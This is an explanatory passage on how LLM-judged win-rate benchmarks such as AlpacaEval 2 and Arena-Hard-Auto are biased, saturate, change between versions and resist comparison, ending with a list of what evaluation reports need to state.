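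A judge can favour its student's answers without recognising them. The three judges did little better than guessing at identifying their students' answers, yet a small trained classifier sorted the answers by teacher with 82.4% accuracy. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style lowered leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test, adding a warning to the judge's prompt against favouring related models didn't help.

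Public leaderboards provide only weak evidence that LLM judges favor models trained on the output of related models. Li, Sun and colleagues found that AlpacaEval 2, which uses an OpenAI model as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models trained on data from OpenAI's models an average of 1.33 places higher than Chatbot Arena did. They had no comparison group of similar models trained without such data, and a shift that small could easily be chance.

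*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes 2024 experiments that trained Llama 3.1 8B in an almost completely circular design. GPT-4o wrote reference answers for the training prompts, rated the student's answers, served as a baseline on AlpacaEval's prompts and judged the results. Three rounds of training raised the student's length-controlled win rate from 31.7% to 45.3%, above Llama 3.1 70B's 41.4%.

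Tsai and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.1 70B as the rater and the same GPT-4o judge. The student reached 40.1%, which is 62% of the original gain. At least some of the improvement therefore didn't depend on GPT-4o's ratings, although the researchers hadn't recorded which LLM wrote the model answers in this run. The gain may have been 5 points smaller because Llama rated answers less accurately, or because its student resembled GPT-4o less. A judge from another company or a group of human raters could have helped separate these explanations, and the researchers list the lack of both among the study's gaps.

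### Saturation and the change of baseline

A fixed baseline eventually becomes too easy to beat. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists the average verdicts for 72 entries in version 0.1, which used GPT-4 from March 2023 as the baseline. Twenty-nine entries average above 0.5, including several small or inexpensive models. OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 has the highest average, 0.79. Its official score would be higher, because a slight preference counts as 0.75 in these averages but as a full win in the official calculation.

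Later models scored even closer to 100%. Wizwand, a site that collects results from papers, lists 98.11% as the best win rate on "Arena Hard". It doesn't give the version, but its best score for version 2.0 is much lower, so the figure probably belongs to version 0.1. Win rates are compressed near 100%, so a new model that beat the top-scoring one 60% of the time would score only about 0.6 points higher.

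Scores fell sharply in version 2.0, which has different prompts, stronger baselines and a different scoring method. Athene-V2-Chat, an open model, was third of the 72 entries in version 0.1, with an average verdict of 0.716. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the same model 14.3% on version 2.0's hard prompts and 24.2% on creative writing, both with style control.

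No formula could convert version 0.1 scores into version 2.0 scores, because models with nearly equal scores on the first could score differently on the second. Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B had an average verdict of 0.715 in version 0.1, almost the same as Athene's, but on version 2.0's creative writing prompts it scored 36.4%, 12 points more than Athene.

Version 2.0 gave developers room to report progress again. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025) reported that the company's model averaged 67.65 across the new version's two prompt sets, compared with 57.80 for a Qwen3 model and 48.55 for one of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. These averages are hard to interpret because each prompt set has its own baseline. NVIDIA had also trained its reward model partly on votes from Chatbot Arena. That should help on a benchmark meant to predict those votes, although it isn't the same as training on the judge's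 preferences.

Version 2.0 now also leaves the strongest models less room to improve. In June 2026, Wizwand listed best scores of 85.9 overall and 90.8 for creative writing. Small models still have much room to improve. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a paper on training models to write concisely, a trained version of Qwen3 4B scored about 21 on hard prompts and 48 on creative writing.

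### Why scores from different set-ups can't be compared

Tsai and colleagues compared every model with both GPT-4o and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, using GPT-4o as the judge each time. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw one.

| Model | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after ordinary DPO | 37.0%, 37.6% | 66.4%, 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.4%, 39.9% | 55.2%, 67.6% |
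| Llama 3.1 8B after three rounds of the new method | 45.3%, 48.3% | 70.2%, 74.6% |

On the length-controlled scores, the 70B model beats the DPO model by 4 points with one baseline and loses by 11 with the other. The 70B model has the higher raw win rate with both baselines, so the length correction probably caused the reversal. The third model's 70.2% on AlpacaEval 2 also can't be compared directly with SimPO's 72.4%, because SimPO's baseline was GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger opponent than the June 2023 GPT-4. Tsai and colleagues warn that none of their scores can be compared with the public leaderboard or with other papers.

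Scores also vary with the language of the prompts. Lushtaku and colleagues ran eight small models on translated Arena-Hard prompts. Olmo 3 7B Think scored 6% in Arabic, Polish and Ukrainian but 24% in Chinese, and the other seven models also did best in Chinese. It is unlikely that all eight are simply better at Chinese. The baseline's answers may be weaker in that language, or the judge may be worse at telling good answers from bad ones, which would pull low scores towards 50%.

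General evaluation software makes it easy to produce more of these incompatible scores. EvalScope's *Arena Mode* guide shows how to compare models using any baseline and judge the user chooses. In its example, Qwen2.5 72B has a win rate of 69.3% against Qwen2.5 7B, with another Qwen model as the judge. The test has only 22 prompts, and the interval is 56.0% to 81.5%. That is fine for a demonstration, but a developer could truthfully report just "a 69.3% win rate".

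### Use in late 2026 and the alternatives

Researchers were still using both benchmarks in autumn 2026, especially to compare training methods. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* reported AlpacaEval 2 scores in October, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* reported Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0 scores in September. Researchers have also applied AlpacaEval's length control to other tasks. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses it to compare translations and finds that it changes win rates by only 1 to 2 points, probably because two good translations of the same text are usually about equally long.

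Some model reports measure conversation in other ways. The conversation results in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (November 2026) cover multi-turn instructions, role-play, emotional understanding and brevity, but don't include an Arena-Hard score. Bolt is a small model for fast conversation, so NVIDIA may still use Arena-Hard for larger models.

Developers can also ask people to compare several models with each other instead of with a fixed baseline. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), twelve Wolof speakers compared answers from five models without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers' adapted 8B model got an Elo rating of 1051, compared with 742 before adaptation and 1112 for the leader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 309-point gap implies that the adapted model would beat the original 86% of the time. This approach suits a language in which nobody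 has shown that an LLM judge is reliable, though the ratings depend on which models are compared.

Rubric scoring grades each reply without comparing it to an opponent's. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, used Kimi K3 as the judge and counted a reply as usable if it was correct, complete, in the right script and stopped on its own. The score is easy to understand, because 50 means that half the replies were usable, but it wasn't very stable. When Kimi K3 marked the same 100 replies four times, it accepted 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them.

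Without the baseline, the scores still depended on other models. The judge saw replies from up to 12 models together, and one version of Agaram scored 38.0, 36.7 and 34.3 in three different groups. Marking each reply on its own would remove the other models' influence, but scores would still vary between repeated runs.

### What a report must state

Meng and colleagues provide much of the necessary information in one small table, which lists the number of prompts, the baseline, the judge, the form of the verdict and the type of score for each benchmark. To make a win rate interpretable, a report needs to state:

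- the benchmark's version, the prompt set, its language and the number of prompts
- the exact version of the baseline and how its answers were generated
- the exact version of the judge, its full instructions and whether it saw the answers in both orders
- the type of win rate, with the raw score beside any corrected one
- the average length of the model's and the baseline's answers
- any relation between the judge and the models that supplied training data
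- which scores for other models come from earlier papers, and whether those papers used the same set-up
- how many versions or settings the developer tried, and how it chose among them
- the uncertainty from the prompts, the judge and, for a training method, repeated training runs

A report should state which type of score it uses, because even one benchmark can have several. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports three official win rates for AlpacaEval 2: the average of the judge's probabilities, the share of outright wins and the length-controlled rate. A report that gives a style-controlled score on Arena-Hard-Auto should also list the other models in the regression.

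The same judge model can score answers differently under different instructions. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0's hard prompts under eight sets of instructions. When the judge gave only a label, without reasoning or writing its own answer first, GPT-4.1 mini's average score fell by 4.1 points. Most of the outcomes that changed became ties.

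Selecting the best-scoring settings or versions can affect a reported score as much as the training method does. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates early in each experiment, and the win rates differed by 5 to 10 points. If developers choose the better setting on the benchmark they later report, the final score will be too high on average. Developers create the same problem when they test many private versions on Chatbot Arena and publish the best, a practice Reiter criticises in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*.

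Published error bars often cover only part of the uncertainty. AlpacaEval's software gave Tsai and colleagues standard errors of at most 0.26 points for length-controlled win rates and up to 1.9 for raw ones. They explain that the smaller figure measures only how well the regression fits, not how much the score would vary with other prompts. Using it to compare two models would produce far too many significant differences.

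An LLM judge's verdicts can change when the same evaluation is repeated. Yorke ran the default set-up three times on the same day, using a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. The average score moved by only about a point, but between any two runs the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. With Arena-Hard-Auto's official scoring, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models. Yorke recommends repeating every set-up unchanged and reporting how much the average moved and the share of prompts whose outcome changed, particularly if developers will use individual verdicts as training labels.
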